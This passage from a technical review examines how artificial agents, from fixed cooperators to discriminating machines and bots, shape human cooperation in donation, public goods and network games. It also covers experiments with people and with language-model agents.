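If the machines are discriminators, they add to the penalty for a bad label, and the condition becomes α + (1 − α)d > c/b. The table gives the share of people who must discriminate under each condition. These shares are new calculations from the payoffs and assume no errors and no copying of machines.

| Machines as a share of everyone | Fixed cooperators, b = 2c | Discriminating machines, b = 2c | Fixed cooperators, b = 5c | Discriminating machines, b = 5c |
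|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Suppose helping takes c = 1 from the helper and gives the recipient b = 2, and 70% of people help only those in good standing. Without machines, good standing is worth 1.4, which is more than the 1 a person gives up to earn it. If machines that always cooperate make up 30% of the population, good standing is worth 0.98, so defecting leaves a person slightly better off.

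Machines that always defect raise the threshold exactly as much as fixed cooperators do. In repeated encounters, fixed cooperators did more damage, but with reputation, a person who refuses to help a machine in good standing also loses the help of discriminators.

If people copy the machine, they become unconditional cooperators, and how well they do depends on the norm. Under Image Score, unconditional cooperators earn more than discriminators whenever discriminators earn more than defectors, because unconditional cooperators never lose standing by refusing to help. Under Stern Judging they earn less than discriminators, because helping people in bad standing lowers both their earnings and their own standing. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) finds the same division when errors are rare. Unconditional cooperators can invade discriminators under Image Score and Simple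 Standing if too few discriminators are in good standing, but they can't under Shunning or Stern Judging. With 2% error rates and b = 2c, "too few" means less than about 92% of discriminators.

### A few discriminating machines are enough

Pires and Santos (2024), in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, model a population of 100 playing the donation game and replace some of the people with machines that all follow one fixed strategy. The remaining people always cooperate, always defect or discriminate, and they switch strategy by the Fermi rule, with a 1% chance of switching at random. Players make the wrong move, observers assign the wrong label, and donors misread a label, each 1% of the time. In some runs observers label the machines as they label people, and in others the machines' label is permanently good or bad.

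Without machines, defection prevails at b = 2c under every norm. Discriminating machines change this as follows.

| Label of the discriminating machines | b/c | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Earned | 1.1 | About 15 machines bring almost full cooperation under Simple Standing and Stern Judging |
| Earned | 2 | About 5 machines do the same; under Image Score cooperation peaks early and then slips slightly; under Shunning the effect is limited |
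| Always good | 2 | Cooperation rises sharply under all four norms |
| Always bad | 2 | A few machines raise cooperation under all norms except Shunning, but more machines lower it again |
| Always bad | 5 | Cooperation drops under Stern Judging, and rises and then falls under Image Score and Simple Standing |

The paper prints the two thresholds as 0.15% and 0.05%, but in a population of 100 these must be the fractions 0.15 and 0.05. It measures cooperation across the whole population, so the results include the machines' own help. As a check, Pires and Santos also tested a norm under which everyone is always in good standing. Cooperation then rose only in proportion to the number of machines, so the machines hardly changed what people did.

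The payoff calculation suggests that far more than five machines would be needed. At b = 2c, five machines lower the share of people who must discriminate only from 50% to 47%. Under Image Score, five are enough partly because discriminators give up almost nothing when nearly everyone defects. Only about 2% of defectors are then in good standing, all because of errors, so a discriminator finds hardly anyone to help and earns about as much as a defector. Chance and copying then determine which strategy spreads, which favours the machines' strategy. Payoffs matter as well, because the effect was weaker but followed the same pattern when Pires and Santos prevented people from copying machines.

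Labelling the machines permanently good helps most under Shunning, because discriminators can then earn a good label by helping them. If the machines are instead labelled permanently bad, they often refuse each other, and reputations fall throughout the population.

### Do unconditional machines lower human cooperation?

In the 2024 model, machines that always cooperate don't raise human cooperation, but they don't clearly lower it. Defectors exploit them, and Pires and Santos report that, excluding the machines' own help, cooperation among adaptive players "remains largely unchanged". By contrast, even a small share of machines that always defect destroys cooperation under every norm, including when b is high.

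Pires (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity*, later summarized the same result more strongly, writing that unconditional machines "incentivize humans to defect, undermining cooperation". The claim about incentives agrees with the payoff calculation, since people lose less by having a bad label when machines help them anyway. The claim that machines undermine cooperation goes further than the 2024 result, and at b = 2c there is also very little human cooperation to undermine.

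In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) report that an agent that always cooperates reduces human cooperation in their model under Image Score and Simple Standing, and that the reduction grows as people meet the agent more often. Under the other two norms, there is mostly no cooperation to lose. People in this model don't copy the agent, so it affects them only through payoffs and reputations. That may be why the harm appears here and not in the 2024 model, though the models also differ in other ways.

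### When people disagree about who is good

The 2025 model also drops the assumption that everyone sees the same labels. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of gossip among language-model agents, criticizes classic models for often assuming this kind of central monitoring. Without shared labels, Ben may refuse to help Ana because he thinks she is bad, while an observer who thinks she is good labels Ben bad. As disagreements multiply, people can no longer tell punishment from exploitation, a problem called the punishment dilemma. In a population of 100 people without machines, cooperation stays near zero under every norm except Image Score, where it stays below 65%.

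Pires and Santos add a single artificial agent, which could also represent many copies that share one set of labels. With probability τ, a person's next encounter is with the agent. In the main version, people judge the agent only by whether it helps, whatever norm they apply to each other. This assumption draws on research in which people judged machines by outcomes and other people by intentions.

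A discriminating agent raises human cooperation under all four norms. A low τ is enough under Image Score and Simple Standing. Under Shunning and Stern Judging, cooperation changes little until τ reaches a higher threshold, then becomes almost universal.

The agent works by making defectors easier to recognize. It meets people far more often than any one person does and labels them by how they treat it, so it quickly identifies those who never help. It then helps cooperators and withholds help from defectors. People also see how others treat the agent, and their own labels come to distinguish defectors from cooperators more clearly. An agent that always helps can't do this, because it treats both groups the same.

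Under Shunning, disagreement rises along with cooperation, because people had previously agreed that almost everyone was bad. When people judge the agent by the same norm they apply to each other, cooperation is higher under Simple Standing and Stern Judging but lower under Shunning.

High cooperation can depend on the agent in a way that the cooperation figures don't show. With b = 3c and Simple Standing, most people end up cooperating unconditionally and only a minority still discriminate. Pires and Santos describe this as people delegating discrimination to the agent. If the agent's operator then switched it off, or made it help everyone, few people would be left to refuse defectors.

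All of this assumes that people give machines a reputation. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, tested this with 116 children aged 8 to 10, who watched a robot play with another child and then played with it themselves. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who had seen it defect. However, the game was close to a stag hunt, so those who defected may have been protecting themselves from a partner they expected to defect. A discriminator in the donation game refuses help for a different reason, which is what the recipient did to someone else.

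### Wrong and manipulated labels

Labelling errors make good standing less valuable. Under Image Score, if observers assign the wrong label with probability e, helping raises the chance of a good label by only 1 − 2e, and it pays when

b(1 − α)d(1 − 2e) > c.

With b = 2, c = 1 and 70% of people discriminating, the population can tolerate an error rate of about 14% without machines. If fixed cooperators make up 20% of everyone, the limit falls to about 5%.

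Missing labels do similar damage. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) studies learning agents that treat anyone whose label they can't see as good. Under Image Score, the agents switch from always defecting to discriminating if γq > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a label and γ is the weight they place on the future. A fixed cooperator acts like a donor who never sees labels, so in the payoff calculation a 30% share of fixed cooperators reduces the value of good standing as much as hiding 30% of labels.

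In the 2024 simulations, cooperation with discriminating machines under Simple Standing and Stern Judging held up until labelling errors were quite frequent, then dropped sharply. Error rates of only 1% noticeably affected results under Image Score and Shunning. Machines with a permanently good label produced the most cooperation at every error rate, but results with them were the most sensitive to errors. Pires and Santos warn against treating the benefit of good labels as a reason to trust AI uncritically.

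Those permanent labels are the closest the model comes to manipulation, and they apply only to machines. A defector might also fake a good label. In the example with 70% discriminators, if machines make up 30% of the population and always cooperate, a fake label is worth 0.98 per round. If the machines discriminate, it is worth 1.58, because the defector then needs the label to get their help too. Discriminating machines thus increase both the reward for fraud and the harm to anyone falsely labeled bad. Machines that always cooperate would still help that person, but they would also help real defectors.

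Machines may also decide who is labeled as being in good or bad standing. Pires and colleagues asked 21 language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios. Most of the models approved of helping people in bad standing but disagreed with one another about refusing them help, so a machine that helps everyone would usually stay in good standing with these models. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to Stern Judging, which produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same labels and almost none when they didn't. Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on their gender and apparent cultural background. A machine that used such labels to decide whom to help could refuse people because of their names.

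## Group games and networks

The main results from two-player games carry over to group games, because a machine's contribution reaches every member equally. On a network, a machine helps only its neighbours, so its effect depends on who they are. Machines that always cooperate can destroy cooperation there, even if they would do no harm in a well-mixed population.

### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to pay 1 into a common pot. The pot grows by a multiplication factor r, and all members then receive an equal share, whether they paid or not. In a group of five, if N of the other four members pay, a contributor ends up with

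r(N + 1)/5 − 1,

and a non-contributor ends up with rN/5. The payoff gap is therefore r/5 − 1, whatever N is. With r = 3, a contributor gets back only 0.6 of the 1 she paid, although the group as a whole gains 2. Contributing pays for the individual only if r is at least 5.

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) tests three policies for machines in the public goods game. It simulates 1,024 players over 10,000 generations, each with a probability of cooperating that starts at 0.5. They play in groups of five, and machines replace a share ρ of each player's four partners. Players with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, while machines leave none. Mutation occasionally gives a player a new random probability of cooperating.

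The table gives the multiplication factor above which players themselves cooperate.

| Machines as a share of a player's partners (ρ) | Machines must cooperate | Players control the machines | Machines mimic the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A machine that must cooperate adds r/5 to the payoff of everyone in its group, including defectors. As in the donation game, this leaves the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors unchanged. In the simulations, players' own cooperation didn't change, so cooperation in the whole population rose only in proportion to the number of machines.

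This result assumes that nobody copies the machines. If players did copy them under the Fermi rule, the donation game's formula for full cooperation would apply, with 1 − r/5 in place of c. At r = 3 and β = 1, everyone would then cooperate once machines made up a third of the population.

When players control the machines, each player has another evolving probability, which sets how often the machines in her group cooperate. It rises towards 1 because each machine's payment brings her r/5 and costs her nothing. Her own payment still costs her 1, so she keeps defecting when r is below 5. Hintze and Adami assume that the machines bear the cost of their own payments, and compare this to a driver who programs an automated car to let her merge. If a player had to cover the machines' payments, then when r is below 5 she would lose 1 − r/5 on each one, and the machines would end up defecting too.

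A mimicking machine cooperates with the same probability as the player whose score the simulation is counting. If that player switches from defecting to cooperating, 4ρ machines on average switch with her. She still pays only 1, but the pot receives 1 + 4ρ more, so cooperating pays when

r ≥ 5 / (4ρ + 1).

An intermediate step in the paper omits a factor of r, but the final formula is correct. A mimicking machine is the group version of a discriminating machine. In a group of two, the same reasoning gives r ≥ 2/(1 + ρ), which is the earlier condition that the machines' share be at least c/b.

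But in a larger group, a machine cannot mimic everyone at once. The simulation avoids this problem by counting only one player's score in each game and having all the machines follow her. Suppose instead that three people and two machines share a pot, and each machine matches the average behaviour of the three people. If one person switches to cooperating, the two machines together add only two thirds of one machine's full contribution, and the threshold is r = 3. Hintze and Adami's formula gives 1.67 for the same group. In general, when machines match the average person, the threshold equals the number of people in the group. Mimicry still helps, but much less than the simulation suggests.

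Mistakes weaken the effect further. Hintze and Adami assume that machines copy without error. If a machine does the opposite of what it should with probability e, the threshold becomes 5 / (1 + 4ρ(1 − 2e)). For ρ = 0.5, a 20% error rate raises the threshold from 1.67 to 2.27.

Fixed cooperators leave the payoff gap between contributing and defecting unchanged only because every contribution adds the same amount to the pot. Suppose instead that the first two contributions each add 6 to a pot shared equally by five players, and further contributions add nothing. A player who contributes 1 then gets back 1.2 if fewer than two others contribute, so she gains by contributing. Two machines that always contribute remove that incentive for everyone else, which is the same crowding out as in the snowdrift game, but in a larger group.

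### Who receives a machine's help on a network

On a network, people play with their neighbours and copy them, so cooperators tend to cluster together. According to *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and May showed in 1992 that this clustering can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their players occupied a square lattice, added up their payoffs from four neighbours, and copied the most successful one. Clusters of cooperators survived because their members mostly helped each other.

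Suppose a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 is played on such a lattice, with cooperators on one side of a straight border and defectors on the other. A cooperator at the border has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so she earns 3 × 3 − 4 = 5. The defector across from her has one cooperating neighbour and earns 3. Cooperation can therefore spread across the border, even though defecting against any neighbour always saves 1.

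If a machine that always cooperates replaces a player deep inside a cluster of cooperators, it helps only other cooperators. Nobody's payoff changes, because the player it replaced was already helping. The machine also never switches to defection, so a cluster can regrow around it after defectors break in.

If the machine is on the defectors' side, next to the border defector, that defector has two cooperating neighbours and earns 6. The border cooperator still earns 5, so she has a reason to copy him. If all four of the machine's neighbours defect, it earns −4, and under strong selection nobody copies it. If 20% of players are machines in random positions, about half of the border defectors have at least one machine among their other three neighbours.

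The donation game gives a different result on a lattice because the machines no longer subsidize both sides equally. In a clustered population, a cooperator gains little from a machine because her neighbours were already helping her, while a defector gains the benefit b from each machine that replaces a defecting neighbour.

Cooperators can also meet each other more often without a fixed network. According to a news report from the American Institute of Physics, a simulation by Majhi made players more likely to meet others with the same strategy, and zealous cooperators then increased cooperation among ordinary players. In a simple version, a player meets someone with her own strategy with probability a and otherwise meets a random partner. In the donation game, a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's is then ab − c. Adding machines doesn't change this gap, but the share of their help that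 reaches defectors falls as a rises.

### Cooperative bots on a lattice

Si, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, tested how cooperative bots affect cooperation on a lattice of 100,000 players with eight neighbours each. Bots made up to half of the population. The game was a donation game with c = g and b = 1 + g, where g is what a player gains by defecting. Players copied their neighbours by the Fermi rule, with β = 10 in the main runs.

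The study compared three types of strategy:

- With discrete strategies, a player either always cooperates or always defects. Of the bots, 90% always cooperated and the rest always defected.
- With continuous strategies, a player has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1 and receives the expected payoff for that level. The bots' level was 0.9.
- With mixed strategies, a player has a probability of cooperating, draws an actual move from it, and receives the payoff for that move. The bots cooperated with probability 0.9.

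Without bots, clusters sustained cooperation as long as g was below about 0.13. In this range, adding bots reduced cooperation with either discrete or continuous strategies. Above 0.13, where clusters couldn't survive on their own, bots raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed below 10% even when half the population were bots. In a population that was half bots, with g = 0.1, Si and colleagues found that bots earned the least on average, cooperating players earned more, and defectors earned the most. This matches the border example, in which machines make defectors the most attractive neighbours to copy.

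At the same β, bots increased cooperation in well-mixed populations of 500, and they stopped doing so only when β exceeded about 100. On the lattice, the harm began at a β of about 1. Below that, bots increased cooperation there too, whatever the type of strategy. The copying effect therefore also occurs on a network, but there too it requires weak selection.

With mixed strategies, bots increased cooperation on the lattice even under strong selection. This happens because a bot defects in about one round in ten, and it earns a lot in that round if its neighbours cooperate. Suppose g = 0.1 and a player is choosing which of two neighbours to copy, both of whom have just defected. One is a bot that three neighbours helped, so it earned 3.3. The other always defects, and only two neighbours helped him, so he earned 2.2. The player copies the bot and then cooperates 90% of the time. If four neighbours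 had helped the defector, he would have earned 4.4 and the player would have copied him. Si and colleagues found that players split into two groups, one using the bots' strategy and the other always defecting.

This advantage depends on what people can observe. When the player sees a neighbour defect and profit, she adopts the neighbour's 90% probability of cooperating, but someone who could see only the latest move would copy the defection. The mixed-strategy result therefore only weakly supports bots that occasionally defect, unless people can tell what a bot usually does.

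In another lattice study, *Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation*, Zhang also finds that fixed cooperators can do harm. Stubborn cooperators and stubborn defectors both prevent clusters of cooperators from expanding, but the stubborn cooperators are mainly responsible. A small amount of noise can counteract this effect.

### Networks with hubs

On a lattice, everyone has the same number of neighbours. Cardillo and Masuda compared three kinds of network, each with 1,000 players and an average of six neighbours per player. In the regular network, everyone has exactly six neighbours, chosen at random. In the random network, the number varies moderately around six. In the scale-free network, most players have few neighbours, but a small number of players, called hubs, have very many. Zealots were placed at random, players summed their payoffs from all their neighbours,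 and β was 10.

In the snowdrift game, more zealots meant less cooperation among adaptive players on all three networks, so crowding out does not require a well-mixed population. Cooperation had the most room to fall on the scale-free network, where nearly everyone cooperated without zealots. At some other snowdrift payoffs, a very small share of zealots brought the scale-free network close to full cooperation, but cooperation fell again when the share was large.

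In the stag hunt, the sudden switch to full cooperation came at a slightly lower share of zealots than the 15% needed in the well-mixed population.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma on the scale-free network, cooperation was absent without zealots but jumped once they made up more than about 25% of the population. The paper's text gives the payoffs for this game as T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, but its table has S = −0.5. The table must be right, because S = 0.5 and P = 0 would make this a snowdrift game.

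Hubs probably cause the jump. With R = 1 and S = −0.5, a cooperator earns a positive total once more than a third of her neighbours cooperate. If a hub has 60 neighbours and 24 of them cooperate, it earns 24 − 18 = 6 by cooperating. A defector linked to the hub who has three neighbours, two of whom cooperate, earns only 3, so he copies the hub. This raises the hub's payoff and makes its other neighbours more likely to copy it. Zealots supply the cooperating neighbours that a hub needs at first.

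The hub's advantage comes from adding up payoffs. The hub earns 0.1 per neighbour and the defector earns 1, so under strong selection the defector would not copy the hub if he compared averages. When Cardillo and Masuda divided each player's payoff by the number of neighbours, the structure of the network made little difference. Whether the jump they found could occur among people therefore depends on whether people envy total success or success per relationship.

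Booker and colleagues also simulated their Samaritan AI on two networks, a 50 × 50 lattice with four neighbours per player and scale-free networks of 1,000 players with four neighbours on average. They used a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, machine shares of up to 40%, and selection strengths of β = 0.1, 1 and 5. Results were similar on both networks. Under weak selection, machines produced high cooperation, which rose with their share, but under strong selection they barely prevented complete defection.

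The paper shows these results only as pictures. The balance formula for well-mixed populations, which ignores clustering, gives rough estimates. Players add up their payoffs from four neighbours, so β = 0.1 has about the same effect as β = 0.4 with average payoffs. At β = 0.1, cooperation among people would be 23% when machines make up 10% of the population, 51% at 20% and 87% at 30%. At β = 1, it would be below 2% even with 40% machines.

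Booker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with network structure having no influence on the final state. The jump that Cardillo and Masuda found is evidence against this as a general rule. One possible reason for the difference is that helpers in the Samaritan runs give up more relative to the benefit they provide. In those runs, c is half of b, so a cooperating hub earns a positive total only if more than half of its neighbours cooperate, compared with more than a third in the other study. Booker and colleagues call their scale-free runs preliminary and warn that placing machines on hubs could change the outcome drastically.

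### Why an intermediate number of agents can work best

Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) find in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* that too many agents can be as unhelpful as too few. Their main simulations use a random regular network of 800 nodes with four neighbours each, under very weak selection (β = 0.002). At each step, one person copies one of her human neighbours, favouring those with higher payoffs. People don't copy agents in the base model, so the agents affect the outcome by changing payoffs and taking up positions in the network.

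None of the agents in the main analysis always cooperates. Neutral agents give nothing to anyone, and the others, which Fu and colleagues compare to Tit for Tat, behave like discriminating machines.

Under this copying rule, a regular network favours cooperation if b/c is larger than the number of neighbours, k. In the main example b/c is 3.5 and k is 4, so the network alone isn't enough. The smallest share of discriminating agents that makes people cooperate more than half of the time is

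(kc/b − 1) / (k − 1),

which is 4.8% in this example. For neutral agents the share is larger by a factor of b/c, or 16.7%.

Even neutral agents help cooperation, because they leave people with fewer human neighbours. If agents fill a share p of the network, a person's human neighbours each have an average of 4 − 3p human neighbours, counting that person. The network favours cooperation when this average is below 3.5, which requires p to exceed 16.7%.

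Adding too many agents undoes the gain in cooperation. A person with several human neighbours can copy the most successful one, but a person with only one copies that neighbour whatever the payoff, so cooperation drifts back towards 50%. Widely scattered agents also keep cooperators from forming clusters and block the paths along which cooperation could spread. In the simulations, cooperation peaked when agents filled between 40% and 50% of the network.

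The paper's general formula also covers agents that always cooperate, with R as the payoff a cooperator gets from them and T as the payoff a defector gets. The table applies the formula to the main example, and its column for fixed cooperators is a new calculation. The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate when agents outnumber people.

| Agents as a share of the network | Fixed cooperators | Neutral agents | Discriminating agents |
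|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| 40% | 46% | 55% | 78% |
| 60% | 48% | 55% | 73% |

Fixed cooperators do worse than agents that do nothing. Both kinds of agent leave people with fewer human neighbours to choose from, but fixed cooperators also give defectors c more than they give cooperators, which cancels the benefit. They raise cooperation a little, but only because payoffs matter less when people have fewer human neighbours, and they can never push it above 50% in this game.

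The same formula agrees with the sign test for well-mixed populations, because the payoffs from fixed cooperators affect it only through R + P − T − S. With the usual snowdrift payoffs and four neighbours, people cooperate more than half the time only if fixed cooperators fill less than two thirds of the network. The finding that an intermediate number works best therefore does not justify filling 40% of a network with machines that always help.

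### Results by game and structure

The table shows how machines that always or nearly always cooperate affect cooperation among adaptive players. Machines occupy random positions in all the network studies.

| Game | Structure | Update rule | Effect on adaptive players' cooperation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, r below 5 | Well-mixed groups of five | Reproduction by payoff, machines not copied | None | Hintze and Adami |
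| Snowdrift game | Regular, random and scale-free networks | Fermi rule, β = 10 | Down in the main runs | Cardillo and Masuda |
| Stag hunt | Regular, random and scale-free networks | Fermi rule, β = 10 | Up suddenly, at slightly under 15% machines | Cardillo and Masuda |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Scale-free network, payoffs added up | Fermi rule, β = 10 | Up suddenly, above about 25% machines | Cardillo and Masuda |
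| Donation game | Lattice and scale-free networks | Fermi rule, β = 0.1 | Up | Booker and colleagues |
| Donation game | Lattice and scale-free networks | Fermi rule, β = 5 | Up very slightly | Booker and colleagues |
| Donation game, discrete or continuous strategies | Lattice with eight neighbours | Fermi rule, β = 10 | Down if g is below 0.13, up slightly above it | Si and colleagues |
| Donation game, mixed strategies | Lattice with eight neighbours | Fermi rule, β = 10 | Up | Si and colleagues |
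| Donation game, b/c = 3.5 | Regular network with four neighbours | Copying among human neighbours by payoff, β = 0.002 | Up slightly, never above 50% | Calculated from the formula of Fu and colleagues |

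## Evidence from people and from language-model agents

The warning about fixed cooperators assumes that people take advantage of machines that always help, and that deployed AI agents behave like such machines. Experiments with people give the first assumption mixed support. The second is wrong for most of the language-model agents (large language models that choose actions in a game or task) tested so far, because they usually stop helping partners who defect. A few cooperate almost unconditionally, but only in particular games and with particular prompts.

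### People in groups with a bot

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied 236 people playing a public goods game in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players, so each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to its contributor. The bot either contributed all 100 tokens every round, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The experimenters told 122 participants that the fourth player was an AI and 114 that it was human. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

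Contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, whatever the label or the bot's strategy. People contributed 0.4 tokens less when they thought the fourth player was an AI, with a 90% interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label is smaller than 5 tokens. That may be slightly too confident, because their test treats the participants as independent, but the three people in a group react to each other, and there were only about 80 groups. If the true standard error is 50% larger, the interval extends past 5 tokens.

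The bot's strategy seemed to matter just as little. People contributed 1.1 tokens more with a bot that never contributed than with one that always did, with a 95% interval from 4.5 fewer to 6.7 more. But this estimate holds the other players' previous contributions constant, and those include the bot's, so it leaves out the main way a bot could influence people. In the same analysis, people contributed 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had contributed in the previous round. If this refers to the average of the other three players, a bot that contributes 100 tokens instead of 0 raises that average by 33 and a person's next contribution by about 5. People would then be slightly following the bot's example rather than exploiting it.

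The bot that always contributed gave each person 37.5 tokens per round whatever that person did, and people didn't contribute noticeably less in response. This is expected, because a fixed cooperator doesn't change the payoff gap between contributing and free-riding in a public goods game. The experiment is therefore a weak test of crowding out, and a snowdrift game would be a better one.

Afterwards, each participant played a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a supposed member of the same group, whom the computer always made cooperate. Participants cooperated slightly more often than they defected, and the label again made no significant difference. Nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, while another 10% to 20% expected cooperation and defected. In this experiment, most people who expected their partner to cooperate did not exploit it.

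The evidence for exploitation comes mainly from games in which people know they are facing a machine. Mutzner and colleagues cite Karpus and colleagues (2021) among studies that link lower cooperation with AI to people exploiting agents they see as less sensitive to social cues and sanctions. They also describe a study by Makovi and colleagues (2025), in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Punishment alone didn't close this gap, but punishment combined with rewards did. However, a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment they cite by Bazazi and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between human and AI partners. Mutzner and colleagues explain the disagreement by arguing that the other humans in a mixed group protect the machine, since anyone who holds back also hurts those humans.

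None of this shows what happens in the long run. Participants in the public goods experiment saw only their own payoff and the group's total, so they couldn't copy a successful free-rider or a generous bot. The experiment therefore cannot measure the copying effect or the selection strength.

Ten rounds are also too few to show how far cooperation would fall. Suppose that people play a donation game, copy only each other by the Fermi rule, and start with 50% cooperating. If selection strength times the cost of helping is 0.1, cooperation falls to 38% after each person has had ten chances to update, and to 1% only after about 92. A ten-round experiment would catch just the start of this decline, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary fall in contributions over repeated rounds that occurred here with all three bots. And because participants didn't know the bot's strategy, they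 had little time to learn that it would keep contributing, whereas someone who deals with the same AI agent every day would find out.

### Cooperation with cooperators and with defectors

Tit for Tat players always cooperate with each other, just as unconditional cooperators do, but they help a constant defector only once. A high average cooperation rate therefore cannot show that an agent cooperates unconditionally. That requires measuring how often it cooperates with defectors.

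Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) measured both rates for four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in *Not a Monolith* (2026) for four models from Chinese laboratories. Each model wrote strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in plain language, which a language model then turned into code. The prompts asked for 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. The table shows how the cooperative strategies behaved under the standard prompt in matches without accidental moves.

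| Model | Cooperation with aggressive strategies | How often those strategies cooperated in return | Cooperation with cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.8% | 29.7% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.0% | 62.9% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.6% | 2.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.1% | 28.1% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
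| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 29.3% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 33.4% | 32.0% | 100% |

For six of the eight models, the cooperative strategies cooperated 0.1 percentage points more than the aggressive strategies they faced. This is one round in 1,000, the same difference Tit for Tat would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "aggressive" strategies themselves cooperated 63% of the time, so the 63% cooperation rate of its cooperative strategies doesn't mean that they tolerate defection. DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most lenient, with a difference of 9 points.

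The average rates don't prove that every strategy is a version of Tit for Tat, but they suggest that few, if any, are fixed cooperators. A single fixed cooperator among Qwen3-Max's 25 strategies would have raised the rate in the first column to about 4%. Because the prompt asked for cooperation, the near-perfect rates in the last column are weak evidence of what the models would do without that instruction. The neutral strategies are more informative, and they were almost as conditional. GPT-5.4 Mini's neutral strategies cooperated 94% of the time with cooperative strategies and 2.4% of the time with aggressive ones.

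In larger groups, an agent can respond only to how many of the others cooperate. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write "Collective" and "Selfish" strategies for three group games. They ran each strategy against every possible sequence of the other players' moves in a four-player game of seven rounds. In the public goods game, the Collective strategies cooperated in 68% of cases for Claude, 67% for GPT and 39% for Gemini. The Selfish strategies cooperated in 8%, 9% and 14%, respectively.

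For comparison, a fixed cooperator would score 100% on this test. An agent that cooperates whenever at least one of the other three cooperated in the previous round would score about 75%, and one that requires all three to have done so would score about 25%. Willis and colleagues find that the typical Collective strategies from Claude and GPT are closer to the lenient rule, and Gemini's to the strict one. The averages alone couldn't have shown this, because a set of strategies in which 68% always cooperate and 32% never do would also score 68%.

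The same models produced less conditional strategies in a collective-risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. GPT's Collective strategies cooperated in 91% of cases, Claude's in 79% and Gemini's in 70%. The strategies come closest to fixed cooperators in this game, which is wasteful because once half of the group has contributed, further contributions achieve nothing.

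### Agents that keep paying beside defectors

In a second collective-risk study, the models chose each move themselves. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave six players 40 units each and let them contribute 0, 2 or 4 units per round for ten rounds. The group's target was 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally. If the group fell short, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. The researchers picked models that companies might use to run many agents, and had each one play with five scripted partners.

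The table shows the average number of units, out of 40, that each model contributed when its partners never contributed and when they contributed 4 every round. The model could not affect the result in either case, because the group could never reach the target with the first kind of partner and would reach it without the model's help with the second. After about six rounds, the history alone was enough to be certain of this, and the table separately lists what the models contributed from then on.

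| Model | Total beside five defectors | Total beside five full contributors | Paid to defectors after the outcome was certain | Paid to full contributors after the outcome was certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.8 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

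Grok 4.20 came closest to being a fixed cooperator, contributing 77% of its endowment when grouped with defectors and 82% when grouped with full contributors. Qwen3-235B also gave most of its endowment to groups of defectors, but gave less when its partners were generous. The other three models almost completely stopped contributing once it was pointless to do so.

In a collective-risk game, comparing an agent's contributions with generous partners and with defectors measures reciprocity less cleanly than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because an agent may hold back when generous partners have already met the target. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed less with generous partners than with defectors, which looks like crowding out. The same thing happened when the language models played each other. In groups with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units, about half of its usual 20, and Claude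 Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also contributed less than an equal share. The nearly unconditional Grok agents therefore lowered the contributions of other language-model agents, as theoretical models with adaptive players predict.

### How prompts, payoffs and versions change the answer

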